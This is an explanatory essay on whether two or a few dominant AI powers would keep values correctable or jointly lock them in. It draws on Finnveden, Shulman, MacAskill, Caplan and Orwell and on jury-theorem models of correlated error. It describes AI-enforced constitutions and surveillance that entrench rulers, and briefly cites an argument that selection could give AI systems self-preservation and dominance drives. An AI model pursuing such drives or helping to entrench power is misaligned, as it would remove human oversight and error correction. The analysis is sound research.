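# Whether a few dominant AI powers would preserve enough pluralism to avoid value lock-in

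## What value lock-in is and why the number of powers might matter

Value lock-in is an event after which the values of powerful actors are very unlikely ever to leave a narrow range. Discussion of it comes mostly from longtermism, a school of moral philosophy that gives great weight to the very distant future. The fear is that whoever holds power at a decisive moment could settle moral and political questions wrongly and leave nobody able or willing to reopen them. Societies have made terrible moral mistakes, such as slavery, and later abandoned some of them. Lock-in of a bad value would prevent its error correction, the process by which a society finds that a value or policy is mistaken and changes it.

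Advanced AI makes value lock-in less remote because it could give rulers ways to stay in control that no earlier ruler had. A familiar fear is that one government or one person would rule the world, but AI might instead leave power with two states, or with a handful of states and companies. The outcome is then much less clear, because rivals might keep one another's mistakes correctable or might together make them permanent.

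### Two ways of defining it

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define a feature of the long-term future as locked in at a certain time if its outcome was notably uncertain before then and only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real chance of happening afterwards. (They use AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.) Lock-in does not require a central authority. Human extinction would qualify, and so would a scattering of independent colonies through space that nobody could ever again coordinate as a whole.

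Global value lock-in occurs when powerful actors who might once have come to adopt many different values all hold values from a much smaller subset, and none is at all likely to adopt one from outside it. Finnveden and his co-authors apply the term only where the effect lasts at least millions of years. Because the definition refers to "actors" in the plural, five governments could meet it as easily as one. It covers both good and bad outcomes, and Finnveden and his co-authors concede that it does not distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of a society that has reflected for a long time and remains open to argument.

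The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), calls this the best definition he knows but finds the word "lock-in" awkward. It suggests a condition that society cannot escape, whereas in some of the cases that worry him most, the people in power could change course at any time but won't. The concept also has no sharp boundary, since "notable" uncertainty is a matter of degree. He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", by which he means effects that could easily have failed to occur, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good the future is. By that standard it could matter for the very long run whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world, even if the winner's system of government later changes dramatically.

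The choice of term matters little, but the point about willingness is relevant to rivalry, because an outside competitor can put pressure on rulers who could change but would rather not.

Lock-in can also happen gradually. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders are secure for ten years, use that time to become secure for another twenty, and use those twenty to gain forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could then come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

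### How AI could hold a constitution in place

MacAskill condenses the technical argument of *AGI and Lock-in* into a procedure. Assume a single dominant power that wants its constitution to last.

1. It aligns an AGI to the constitution, which means building a system that understands the text and has its enforcement as a goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means to enforce. The AGI might run the country outright. Or all military and police machines might have to obey the constitution, accept the AGI's ruling in doubtful cases, and stop anyone from building machines with other loyalties.
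3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original from time to time to examine the systems then in service, which will have learned and changed on the job. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and asking them what the US Constitution means.

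Storing an AI system's values intact is easier than preventing them from drifting. With several copies of the same digital data, the chance that random damage alters the majority falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. But a system can process every bit correctly and still come to value something new because it has learned a fact or encountered an argument. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest running many fresh copies of the original system, giving each a different summary of the situation, and comparing their judgments. If some argument reliably led the copies to reject the founding values, a cautious institution could keep its systems away from that argument. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy and technological progress altogether. However, an argument may change minds because it is right, so blocking it to keep values stable could also prevent the institution from correcting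 its errors.

The three are confident that information could be preserved and that an institution that already dominates could be defended. They are less certain about alignment and drift, where they know of no credible objection to total stability but cannot rule out every source of change. They argue that such an institution is feasible but say little about whether anyone would build it.

The argument also depends on dominance more than it may first seem. A dominant institution could ban competing AI, so its own systems would not have to be the best available. It could spend years testing each one or choose stagnation. A state with a capable rival could not do this, or could not do it without falling behind. MacAskill notes that a single country could still carry out the procedure within its own borders. The result could last indefinitely if that country later came to dominate the world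 or kept a share of global power.

### Why regimes have not lasted

*AGI and Lock-in* lists four things that have destabilized governments: foreign intervention, aging and death, technological and social change, and internal rebellion. The list is not presented as complete, and its items overlap, but it is useful here because AI would not affect all four in the same way.

Aging and death are one source of change in values. When a ruler dies, the successor may want something else, and in democracies each generation brings its own views. AI systems do not age, and AI might help develop medicine that slows or stops aging in people. It is unclear how much this would matter. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg found that without aging, the average dictator would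 stay in power only about four years longer.

New technology has changed values by rewarding some over others. Farming brought larger groups together and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and his co-authors expect this pressure to fade once a regime has obedient AI, because such systems could operate any new technology for a ruler with any beliefs. They expect it to disappear at technological maturity, when nothing important is left to invent. This is plausible within a single state, but less so between states of similar strength, where an invention that suits one side's values could still decide who wins. Their argument assumes a coalition that has no equal.

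Rebellion comes in two forms. In the first, people the regime depends on, such as soldiers or security police, launch a coup or stand aside while others do. Replacing those people with aligned AI removes this threat, and with it one of the oldest limits on rulers' power, their dependence on human cooperation. In the second, the population rises against a regime whose supporters stay loyal. Such an uprising becomes hopeless if the regime's advantage in force is large enough, and AI could make surveillance cheap enough to cover everyone.

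Foreign intervention is different because no government can abolish it by reorganising itself. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended in military defeat after twelve years. Foreign influence can also bring change without war. Caplan argues that visibly richer and happier societies abroad caused Soviet party members to lose faith in their own system. Japan, which had almost given up firearms during its isolation, took them up again after an American fleet appeared in 1853. These pressures would end only if the outsiders disappeared or lost the ability or the wish to interfere.

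So if AI weakens the three internal sources of change, outside rivals become a more important check on lock-in, and that check depends on how many powers there are.

### Singletons and poles

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, introduced the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation. A democratic world republic would count, and a singleton could contain great variety if it chose to. It could also solve problems that rival states cannot, especially arms races. Bostrom lists the ordinary remedies for a failing state: competitors overtake it, other states intervene, its people emigrate, foreign technology reaches it, and happier societies serve as a model for reform. None of these would operate in a bad singleton,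 because there would be no outsiders.

Economists call a market with two sellers a duopoly and a market with a handful an oligopoly. The same terms can describe a world with two poles or a handful. A pole is a state, together with its allies and AI developers, that is strong enough to resist every other pole. A rich country that depends on a stronger one for its defence and its AI therefore belongs to the stronger country's pole. A power center is any body that can reach, act on and defend its own judgment, such as a state, a company, a court or a political party. One pole can contain many power centers or hardly any.

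Bostrom extends the term "singleton" even to a world in which all advanced cultures have come to accept the same values. Where several powers can still resist one another, a clearer name for that outcome is joint lock-in, meaning lock-in across several powers at once.

### How few powers there are in late 2026

In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, describes the AI world as "currently bipolar", with the United States and China dominant. But the United States has far more hardware. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a tracker that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026. Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers brought in the equivalent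 of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2025, roughly a third of China's total. Even so, a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia that Epoch examined has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the largest American one.

The gap in models is narrower. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capability index from 2023 to about the end of 2025 came from the United States, with Chinese models seven months behind on average. More recent rankings vary by task. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report on a ranking by blind user votes, lists the best Chinese model as 22nd overall but ninth in front-end coding in the last full week of November 2026. These results suggest that "bipolar" overstates how evenly matched the two countries are in AI, but they don't settle whether China is a pole, because the ability to resist also rests on nuclear weapons, industry and territory.

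Below the level of states, the leading developers form an oligopoly, and nearly all of it sits in one country. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers used at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
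| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

No developer has stayed in front for long. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capability index for roughly a year after March 2023, and the next-longest lead was a little over three months. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), which scores models on a composite of tests, ranked Anthropic and OpenAI models in the top five places, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 57. By mid-November, Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and led with 65 points, PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

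But companies that compete closely can still depend on one another. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Anthropic rents computing power from its competitors Google and SpaceXAI. Chip fabrication is even more concentrated, with a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, making almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

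The developers' own share of computing power may grow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all five developers probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. If those two held 20% and kept growing a third faster than the world total, they would reach about 80% within five years. The newsletter presents this as a naive illustration, and funding for that growth may well run out first.

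### Rivals as a check, or as partners

If AI leaves a few dominant powers, each will have competitors. A government that entrenches a bad value at home may see others outgrow it, take in its emigrants or show its people a better life, and it would be at a disadvantage if it stopped learning. But a few governments may also find it easy to reach agreements, perhaps through treaties that AI systems enforce. They may share a mistake, so that none can show the others an alternative. Or each may close off its own sphere and leave the rest alone, which would be easier under defense-dominance, when holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it.

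The number of powers might also fall to one. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, and MacAskill expects that if AI begins to improve very rapidly, a small lead could soon become decisive. Pluralism would then be temporary, and what people settled or left open during that time would matter most.

No one has observed AI-enabled lock-in, and no one could confirm it quickly. If a state handed the enforcement of its constitution to an AI system, observing it for ten years would show only that the arrangement had lasted that long. All the evidence is therefore indirect. Historians can compare rival states, but those states had mortal rulers and human soldiers. Researchers can measure collusion or shared error precisely in small groups and current AI models, but only over hours or months and at low stakes. Formal models can cover any span of time, but their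 results depend on what the modeller assumes about the powers involved.

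## The arguments that a few powers keep the future open, or close it together

The arguments for having several powers are mostly arguments against having only one. Critics of world government point out that it would have no outsiders to force it to change, and infer that a world with outsiders is safer. They may be right, but two or three powers could also block change together, so it is unclear how much safer a world with so few would be.

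### Why rivals might keep values correctable

The argument for openness runs roughly as follows.

1. Rivals expose each other's failures, because people in one pole can see how people in another live.
2. Rivals shelter each other's dissidents, who can go on arguing from abroad.
3. Rivals punish stagnation, because a pole that stops learning falls behind in wealth or weapons.
4. Rivals differ, so when one of them is mistaken, another probably isn't.
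5. Therefore a bad value is less likely to last among several poles than under a single world government.

Supporters usually leave the fourth premise unstated, though the others do little without it.

Bryan Caplan argued in Econlib (2005) that totalitarian rulers face a dilemma. Their regime lasts only if each leader hands power to another believer, so it has reason to keep future leaders away from foreign ideas. But while freer countries exist, it must let those future leaders learn about the outside world or fall dangerously behind, and what they learn demoralizes them. Caplan concluded that the great political danger is movement towards world government. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of Khrushchev, who relaxed the Soviet system after Stalin. Following Caplan, it attributes such reforms to news of better-off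 rivals.

MacAskill makes a more general argument in his essay for Forethought. Competition between people, companies, countries and ideologies is one reason societies change, and a world government, even one that is not a dictatorship, would face no competition from outside. Neither would a truly hegemonic country. A world dictatorship would also harm moral debate, because progress often depends on people having to justify their views to opponents, and the dictator would not have to. MacAskill claims only that global institutions could last longer than others, not that two or three powers would provide enough competition to keep societies changing.

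The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* makes the point about dissidents, warning that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". With two powers, they could move from one to the other, provided the first let them leave and the second let them in.

All this depends on a military balance in which the powers are secure enough that none can conquer the rest, but not so secure that they can fall behind without consequences. Even then, competition penalizes only policies that weaken a state, so a cruel policy that drains little money or military strength could survive any number of rivals. Exposure to a better alternative might correct it, but only if the people who hear of the alternative take it seriously and can act on it. On Caplan's account, Soviet party members took Western prosperity as evidence about their own system. But a government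 can just as easily dismiss a rival's example as enemy propaganda, and the rivalry gives it a reason to.

AI could also remove Caplan's dilemma, which exists because a regime depends on people to do its work. If obedient AI systems studied foreign science and ran the ministries, a ruler could keep up with freer countries without exposing any possible successor to foreign ideas.

Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, argued in a 2026 analysis that a more geographically diverse AI market would reduce groupthink and keep developers from converging on a narrow idea of what to build. The market it wants to diversify is one dominated by two countries and a small number of companies within them. Its argument therefore supports having many centers of AI development, but gives little reason to think two would be enough.

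### Agreement among incumbents

Several powers could reach joint lock-in by agreeing to protect one another's position, by all making the same mistake, or by closing themselves off from one another.

Rulers of competing powers could reach agreements because they all want to stay in power at home. They might return each other's dissidents, stop broadcasting criticism across the border, or jointly deny advanced AI to everyone else. They would not always need a treaty, because rivals can collude tacitly, keeping a shared advantage because each expects retaliation if it stops cooperating. This can work when they deal with each other repeatedly and care enough about the future.

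Such bargains have usually been fragile, because a government can cheat in secret or change its mind under a new leader. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that AI could solve this commitment problem. Governments that disagree about a great deal could jointly design AI systems whose goals embody a compromise, then give those systems the military means to enforce it. MacAskill describes how two countries might do this. They would follow much the same procedure as a single power that wants to preserve its constitution, but they would also need a verifiable agreement that every military and police AI and robot in both countries will be aligned with the treaty. To verify this, each side would have to examine the other's models and identify their goals, which would take large advances in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. MacAskill thinks that both parties might want some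 treaties of this kind, though not necessarily permanent ones, because they would avoid war and economic conflict.

The riskiest time would be the handover of enforcement, because either country might prefer to attack if it could win a war before the treaty's systems took control. Each country would also have to let the other's inspectors see its most secret systems. The governments would therefore have to communicate far more closely than rivals normally do, but their citizens could still have no contact, and neither country would have to learn anything from the other about how to live.

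Whether such a treaty locks in values depends on what it protects. A permanent ban on a type of weapon would leave most moral questions open, but a guarantee that each signatory's ruling party stays in power would not. Finnveden and his co-authors note that an institution could also resist all but a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Powers could in principle use an enforced treaty to keep themselves open to correction. However, this argument concerns what is feasible, and its proponents think reaching agreement would be a much bigger obstacle than the expense.

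### The same mistake everywhere

Even powers that disagree deeply could go wrong in the same way. MacAskill describes how this could happen without a dictator or a treaty. Moral progress may depend partly on new generations who do not inherit all their parents' views. Once people can choose the values of the minds they create, they may give those minds the moral norms of the day and lose this source of change. If the major powers all did so within a few years of one another, any errors they shared at the time would become permanent in all of them. If governments had been able to do this in 1700, many might have made the acceptance of slavery permanent.

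Correlated error, the tendency of supposedly separate judges or AI models to be wrong together more often than they would be by chance, could have a similar effect. Governments whose AI advisers had similar training might get the same bad advice, and each believe it had reached its conclusion independently.

An additional power helps only to the extent that its mistakes are independent of the others'. Military strength makes no difference to this, and a willingness to learn from rivals is useless if no rival has a better answer. Communication between the powers could even do harm by spreading one set of assumptions to all of them.

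### Orwell's closed spheres

The idea that a few powers might divide the world and close it off is at least as old as nuclear weapons. In *You and the Atom Bomb*, a 1945 essay for the magazine *Tribune*, George Orwell proposed a rough rule that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. Muskets had helped the American and French revolutions succeed, but only three or four countries could build an atomic bomb. By Orwell's count, five states had been capable of major war in 1939 and three remained in 1945, and he thought the number might ultimately fall to two.

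Orwell feared that the atomic bomb would lead to "an epoch as horribly stable as the slave empires of antiquity". He thought its owners were more likely to agree tacitly never to use it on each other, and to threaten only those who could not retaliate, than to fight the bigger wars many people expected. The world would become three empires, each cut off from the others and ruled by an oligarchy that chose its own members. Revolt would be hopeless and conquest impossible, and he saw little that might upset the balance except slow changes in population.

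A few years later, Orwell, in *1984*, worked out how such a system might sustain itself. A forbidden book inside the novel explains that rulers have always tried to impose false beliefs, but that war used to limit them. A state could hold false beliefs about politics or religion, but it needed accurate ones to design a gun, and inefficient nations eventually lost. Each of the novel's three superstates is too strong for the other two to defeat even together, so war no longer imposes this limit. They fight endlessly at the margins without threatening one another's heartlands, and the fighting consumes wealth and justifies party rule. Ordinary citizens may not learn foreign languages or meet foreigners, because they would discover that foreigners are much like themselves and that most of what the party has told them is false. The three official philosophies are almost identical. The book adds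 that a permanent peace, with each state secure inside its borders, would have much the same effect as the permanent war.

Orwell thus describes a world with several powers in which nobody exposes anyone's failures, shelters anyone's dissidents or punishes stagnation. It is a useful counterexample to the idea that rivalry alone keeps the future open, but it is fiction, and its stability depends on science having almost died out in all three states at once. The rulers can ignore facts only as long as they keep up with their rivals' military technology, which is easy while little research is being done. If one state allowed free inquiry again, it could gain an advantage and force the others to respond, and real governments would find that hard to resist. AI might make such a world less dependent on scientific decline, though, if obedient systems could do the research while the population remained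 ignorant.

Nuclear weapons also did not seal off the real superpowers as Orwell expected. A retrospective in the Los Angeles Times, *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013), notes that he did not foresee what would happen when one of the superstates collapsed. The Soviet Union dissolved even though it had an enormous nuclear arsenal and nobody had conquered it.

AI could fall on either side of Orwell's rule. Very few organisations have the computing power to develop a leading model, which makes AI resemble the bomb. But copying and running a finished model costs much less, and Chatham House expects advanced tools to become cheaper and need less expertise, so that smaller states and groups outside government could catch up.

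Chatham House also thinks countries could close off their technology markets until their systems no longer work together. This would separate the powers much as Orwell imagined, but it might not bring stability. States that share technology have a reason to hold back from attacking each other, because an attack can spread to their own systems. In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack, which investigators attributed to Russian proxies targeting Ukraine, did an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide and also harmed Russian-linked systems. Countries that no longer depend on the same systems may lose some of that restraint.

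### When nobody can win by attacking

Defense-dominance would make closed spheres easier to maintain, and MacAskill argues that it could preserve a balance of power even if no country came to dominate. When conquest is no longer worthwhile, borders stay fixed and whoever holds resources at the start can keep them.

In the past, defenders' advantage never lasted. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until someone found a way to overcome them. MacAskill's argument that a division of power could become permanent therefore requires defenders to have the advantage when technology reaches its limits, so that no later invention can remove it. His main example is settlement in space. If it is extremely hard to seize a star system from its occupants, the first groups to claim star systems could hold them indefinitely and keep the share of power they had at the time. This is speculative, and a lasting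 advantage for defenders would be much harder to guarantee on Earth.

Values within a country can still change when its borders are fixed, because people can compare their lives with those of their neighbours and some can leave. A fixed balance of power becomes joint lock-in only if the governments also prevent change at home, through censorship, closed borders or AI enforcement. Defense-dominance could also protect openness. If a dreadful ideology takes over one pole, that pole can't invade the others, so an alternative survives. The others can also experiment with policies that weaken them a little without being invaded. Defense-dominance is therefore the military condition that most protects diversity between poles, but it also removes the strongest outside pressure on each of them.

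### From a few secure years to permanent security

A government could gain permanent control without having the means to do so at the start. Under what MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity, a regime uses each period of security to obtain a longer one. Whether it can last forever depends on whether its risk of losing power keeps shrinking quickly enough. If the risk stays at 10% in every period, the regime has about a 35% chance of surviving ten periods and is certain to fall eventually. If the risk starts at 10% but halves each period, to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the regime has about an 81% chance of never falling.

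A capable rival can prevent a decline in the risk that a regime will fall. Even if the regime is safe from coups, a neighbour may invade, pull ahead or win over its population. As long as that risk stays above some minimum, the regime cannot become permanent. Agreements between the powers and defense-dominance, where defending is easier than attacking, matter because they could remove this outside risk for every power at once.

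*AGI and Lock-in* gives several reasons why such a process might start without anyone intending a permanent result. The parties could spread the cost over time, improve the technology gradually, and put off deciding which values to preserve. AI could also accelerate technology and politics so much that leaders would see a lifetime's worth of wars and upheavals in a few years, and they might build central enforcement of international agreements simply to survive. Adding more stability could then take little further effort. MacAskill adds that the whole world might first commit only to some minimal moral norms, which could gradually lead to much more extensive lock-in. A ten-year pact between two poles to prevent war could grow in the same way, if each renewal added a little more protection for the governments that signed it.

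Rivalry has a similar weakness. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that if a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. Competing powers could avoid a joint settlement for decades and still reach one later. To keep the future open, the chance of such a settlement would also have to fall over time, and competition alone gives no reason to expect that.

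### Whether competition wears values away

A different worry is that competition between powers will change their values for the worse. Bostrom considered this in 2004 in connection with human evolution, and the political scientist Allan Dafoe took it up in 2020. In value erosion, as this is called, competitive pressures permanently and drastically reduce what humanity could have achieved. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, examines the broader possibility of an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

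Assadi's historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same land, supported larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer or the descendant of one, although no one had chosen this for humanity. The process could be much faster among digital minds, because they could copy and modify themselves. Minds that worked harder would displace the rest. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, digital minds might cease to be conscious if consciousness gave them no economic advantage.

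Modern states keep many policies that put them at a disadvantage. Assadi mentions countries that restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels even though nuclear power is generally safer. He suspects that this freedom is temporary. It exists because people today live far above subsistence and technology changes so quickly that competition has little time to eliminate inefficient practices, and both conditions may end.

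Assadi identifies three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between several powers, or a defensive advantage strong enough to let each society ignore its competitors. If competition would otherwise be certain to decide the outcome, an evolutionary future is at least as likely as the absence of all three. If each has an even chance of appearing, given that the ones before it have not, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least one in eight. Assadi does not endorse any particular estimate.

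A more optimistic reply is that people could direct the competition. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, answers the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. The paper argues that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it, and compares the development of AI to the domestication of animals. This is persuasive for a single developer choosing which models to keep, but less so for rival developers or states, each of which may feel compelled to choose the most competitive model. To direct the competition together, they would need an agreement, for instance to ban certain modifications to digital minds and inspect one another for compliance.

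But the three safeguards against value erosion also make value lock-in easier. A world government is a singleton, coordination between powers can entrench them, and a strong defensive advantage can freeze a balance of power. Humanity may want enough agreement to prevent the most damaging kinds of competition and enough rivalry to correct that agreement later, but nobody has shown how to maintain both for long. If obedient AI systems serve any set of values equally well, competition could do less to erode good values but also less to discourage bad ones.

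### Whether several powers make a good outcome likelier

Even if several powers keep their differences, the result may be bad. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised this doubt when discussing the fragility of value, the claim that a future shaped intensely around one set of values will be nearly worthless by the standard of a slightly different set. Many people feel that this matters less when power is divided. Carlsmith asks why dividing power should help someone whose exact values none of the powers holds, and he has not found a strong answer.

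He imagines AI systems dividing up the universe. One fills its share with paperclips, another with staples and a third with thumbtacks. The result is more varied than a universe full of paperclips, but no better for anyone who cares about human flourishing. The powers might instead bargain, agree on a single combined set of goals and act as one agent. This would be a moral trade, a deal that leaves holders of different values each better off by their own standards. Such trades help only those who have something to bargain with.

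Carlsmith considers several replies. One of the powers might share your values, but it is unlikely to share them exactly. Rivals might prevent each other from pursuing any goal to an extreme, though he cannot think of a compelling example. They might also influence one another in ways that make the whole healthier than its parts. He thinks this idea is worth exploring, but nobody has spelled it out. He is also unsure whether value is fragile when nobody pursues a goal to extremes.

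His doubt applies most directly to closed spheres, where each power does as it likes with its own share. It is weaker where the powers still argue and trade with each other, because their values may change as they do. The answer therefore depends on whether rivals learn from each other.

### What the arguments predict

The arguments concern a future that nobody can observe, but they make claims about rivals in general that existing evidence can test.

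- If rivals shelter dissent, thinkers in politically divided regions should have escaped censorship more often than thinkers in unified ones, and new ideas should have survived there more easily.
- If rivalry forces reform, governments should have changed course after a competitor exploited their failures or outperformed them. If it mainly hardens them, repression should have grown when the rivalry was most intense.
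- If a small number of powers makes agreement easy, two or three competitors should collude more often than six or ten, whether they are people, companies or AI systems.
- If powers tend to make the same mistakes, AI models from different developers and countries should give the same wrong answers more often than chance predicts.
- If closed spheres are stable, governments inside a great power's recognised sphere of influence should have resisted change for longer than similar governments elsewhere, at least while the great power was willing to support them.
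- If Caplan's dilemma still holds, states that censor heavily should struggle to stay near the frontier of AI. If AI has dissolved it, they should be able to keep up while becoming more closed.
- If the chance to leave restrains governments, they should treat people better where skilled workers can easily move to a rival, and the effect should weaken when the rival stops admitting them.

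## Formal models of how many independent powers are enough

The simplest formal argument for having several powers is that if one locks in a grave moral error, another may not. Suppose each of n powers has probability p of locking in the error, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do is pⁿ. If p is one half, that chance is 25% with two powers and about 3% with five.

Real powers are not independent. Their rulers may strike a bargain, or they may all hold the same mistaken belief. Let c be the probability that some common cause makes every power err at once. The chance that all are wrong is then

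c + (1 − c)pⁿ

With p at 0.5, this gives:

| Number of powers | All wrong if c = 0 | All wrong if c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 65% |
| 2 | 25% | 47.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 32.2% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 30% |

When c is 0.3, going from two powers to five removes about 15 percentage points of risk, and adding any number of further powers would remove only two more. Reducing c works better. With c at 0.1, two powers have a 32.5% chance of both being wrong, about the same risk as five powers with c at 0.3.

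These values of p and c are only illustrations, and nobody has measured either for moral errors. The closest measurements are of how often AI models make the same mistakes, which is only one possible common cause. The value of c would also change with the number of powers. Two governments could probably reach a joint settlement more easily than ten, but ten governments that all relied on one AI developer might share more errors than two that each had their own developer.

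The formula also treats the world as safe if even one power gets the question right, which makes sense only if the others can learn from it. If each power rules a closed sphere of equal size, the expected share of spheres under the error is c + (1 − c)p, however many powers there are. In the example with a common cause, that share is 65%. More powers would make it less likely that the whole world was wrong, but they would not lower the average person's chance of living under the error.

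If one bad power can ruin things for everybody, adding powers is harmful. If each power independently has a 50% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is 75% with two powers and 97% with five.

### Juries and the effective number of judges

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet published the best-known theorem about many judges. Arrhenius and Markström (2024) state it in *More, better or different?* for an odd number of jurors who vote independently, each with the same fixed probability, above one half, of choosing correctly. As the jury grows, the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1. If each juror is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of five 68%, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

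If jurors are each right less than half the time, Condorcet's jury theorem implies that a larger jury is more likely to be wrong. When most governments accepted slavery, for example, polling more of them would have made a majority in favor of it more likely.

Great powers do not settle moral questions by majority vote, and two of them cannot form a majority unless they already agree. Condorcet's jury theorem is useful here mainly because the cases where it fails show when an extra judge adds nothing. Jurors need not be equally competent if their average competence is high enough, but their independence matters more. In 1992 Krishna Ladha proved a version of the theorem for correlated votes. Let d be the amount by which the expected number of correct votes exceeds half the jury, and σ² the variance of that number. The majority is right with probability at least d²/(σ² + d²). Positive correlation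 raises the variance and so lowers this minimum, although the true probability can be well above it.

A simpler way to see the cost of correlation is to ask how many independent judges a correlated group is worth. Leslie Kish worked this out in 1965 for surveys in which people from the same place tend to give similar answers. If every pair of n judges has correlation ρ, their effective number is

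n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) applies the same formula to teams of language models. With a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, two judges are worth 1.33 independent ones, five are worth 1.67, and a hundred are worth 1.98. The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is two here. Even a correlation of 0.01 would limit millions of judges to the equivalent of a hundred independent ones.

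One can convert the common cause in the redundancy formula into a correlation. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) does this for models in which an opinion leader sways the voters. For the redundancy formula, the correlation between two powers' errors is c(1 − p) / (c + (1 − c)p), or about 0.23 when c is 0.3 and p is 0.5. Five such powers are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones, and no number of them is equivalent to more than 4.3.

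However, the effective number measures how much averaging reduces random error, not the chance that all the powers fail together. If 4.3 independent powers were each wrong 65% of the time, all would be wrong about 15% of the time. With an unlimited number of the powers in this model, the figure is actually 30%, because adding powers does not remove the common cause. The parameter c is therefore a better measure of the risk of joint lock-in.

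Shared evidence is one common cause that can make votes dependent. Dietrich and List point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that Condorcet's independence assumption fails when all jurors see the same body of evidence, as they arguably do in every courtroom. If that evidence is misleading, adding more careful jurors will not help. The slides for *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises* try to preserve independence by assuming only that votes are independent given all their common causes. But this makes it much harder to assume that each voter is probably right, because some of those common causes mislead everybody. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) conclude in *Jury Theorems* that independence and competence, the two premises of most jury theorems, are in fundamental tension.

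*On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) shows that an arbitrarily chosen sequence of voters, even independent ones, will almost surely fail to meet the theorem's conditions unless better reasoners get more weight. Rivalry between powers instead gives more weight to wealth and force, which may have little to do with moral judgment.

Majorities are more reliable when the powers' errors are negatively correlated. If five powers are each right 60% of the time, and exactly three are right on every question, the majority is never wrong. Rivals might move somewhat closer to this if each deliberately rejected whatever the other believed. A government that abolishes a practice only because its enemy defends it preserves an alternative and may be right by luck, but it could just as easily reject something good for the same reason.

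### Diverse problem-solvers and how much they should talk

In jury theorems, judges differ only in how often they are right. In Lu Hong and Scott Page's 2004 model, by contrast, problem-solvers help each other because they get stuck at different solutions. Each one searches a set of possible solutions, moves only to better ones, and stops when their method finds no further improvement. The group then continues from the best solution anyone has found. In the model, nobody can reach the best solution from every starting point, but someone in the pool can improve on any other solution.

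Under these conditions, Hong and Page proved that a randomly chosen team will outperform a team of the individually best solvers if the pool is large enough. As the pool grows, the best solvers become so similar that they all get stuck on the same solution. A random team is more likely to include someone who can improve on it.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that this theorem is close to trivial, because it compares a group that is assumed to always find an improvement with what amounts to many copies of one person. She also found an error in the theorem's original statement, and argued that the accompanying computer simulation showed that randomness helps a search, which is weak evidence about diverse people.

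A deeper problem with applying the model to great powers is that it assumes everyone agrees on which of two solutions is better and adopts the better one as soon as someone finds it. That might be true of governments looking for a cheaper vaccine. But governments that disagree about liberty or religion have no shared scale for comparing their answers, and value lock-in concerns those disagreements. The theorem also requires a large pool to draw from, so it has very little bearing on a world with two or five powers.

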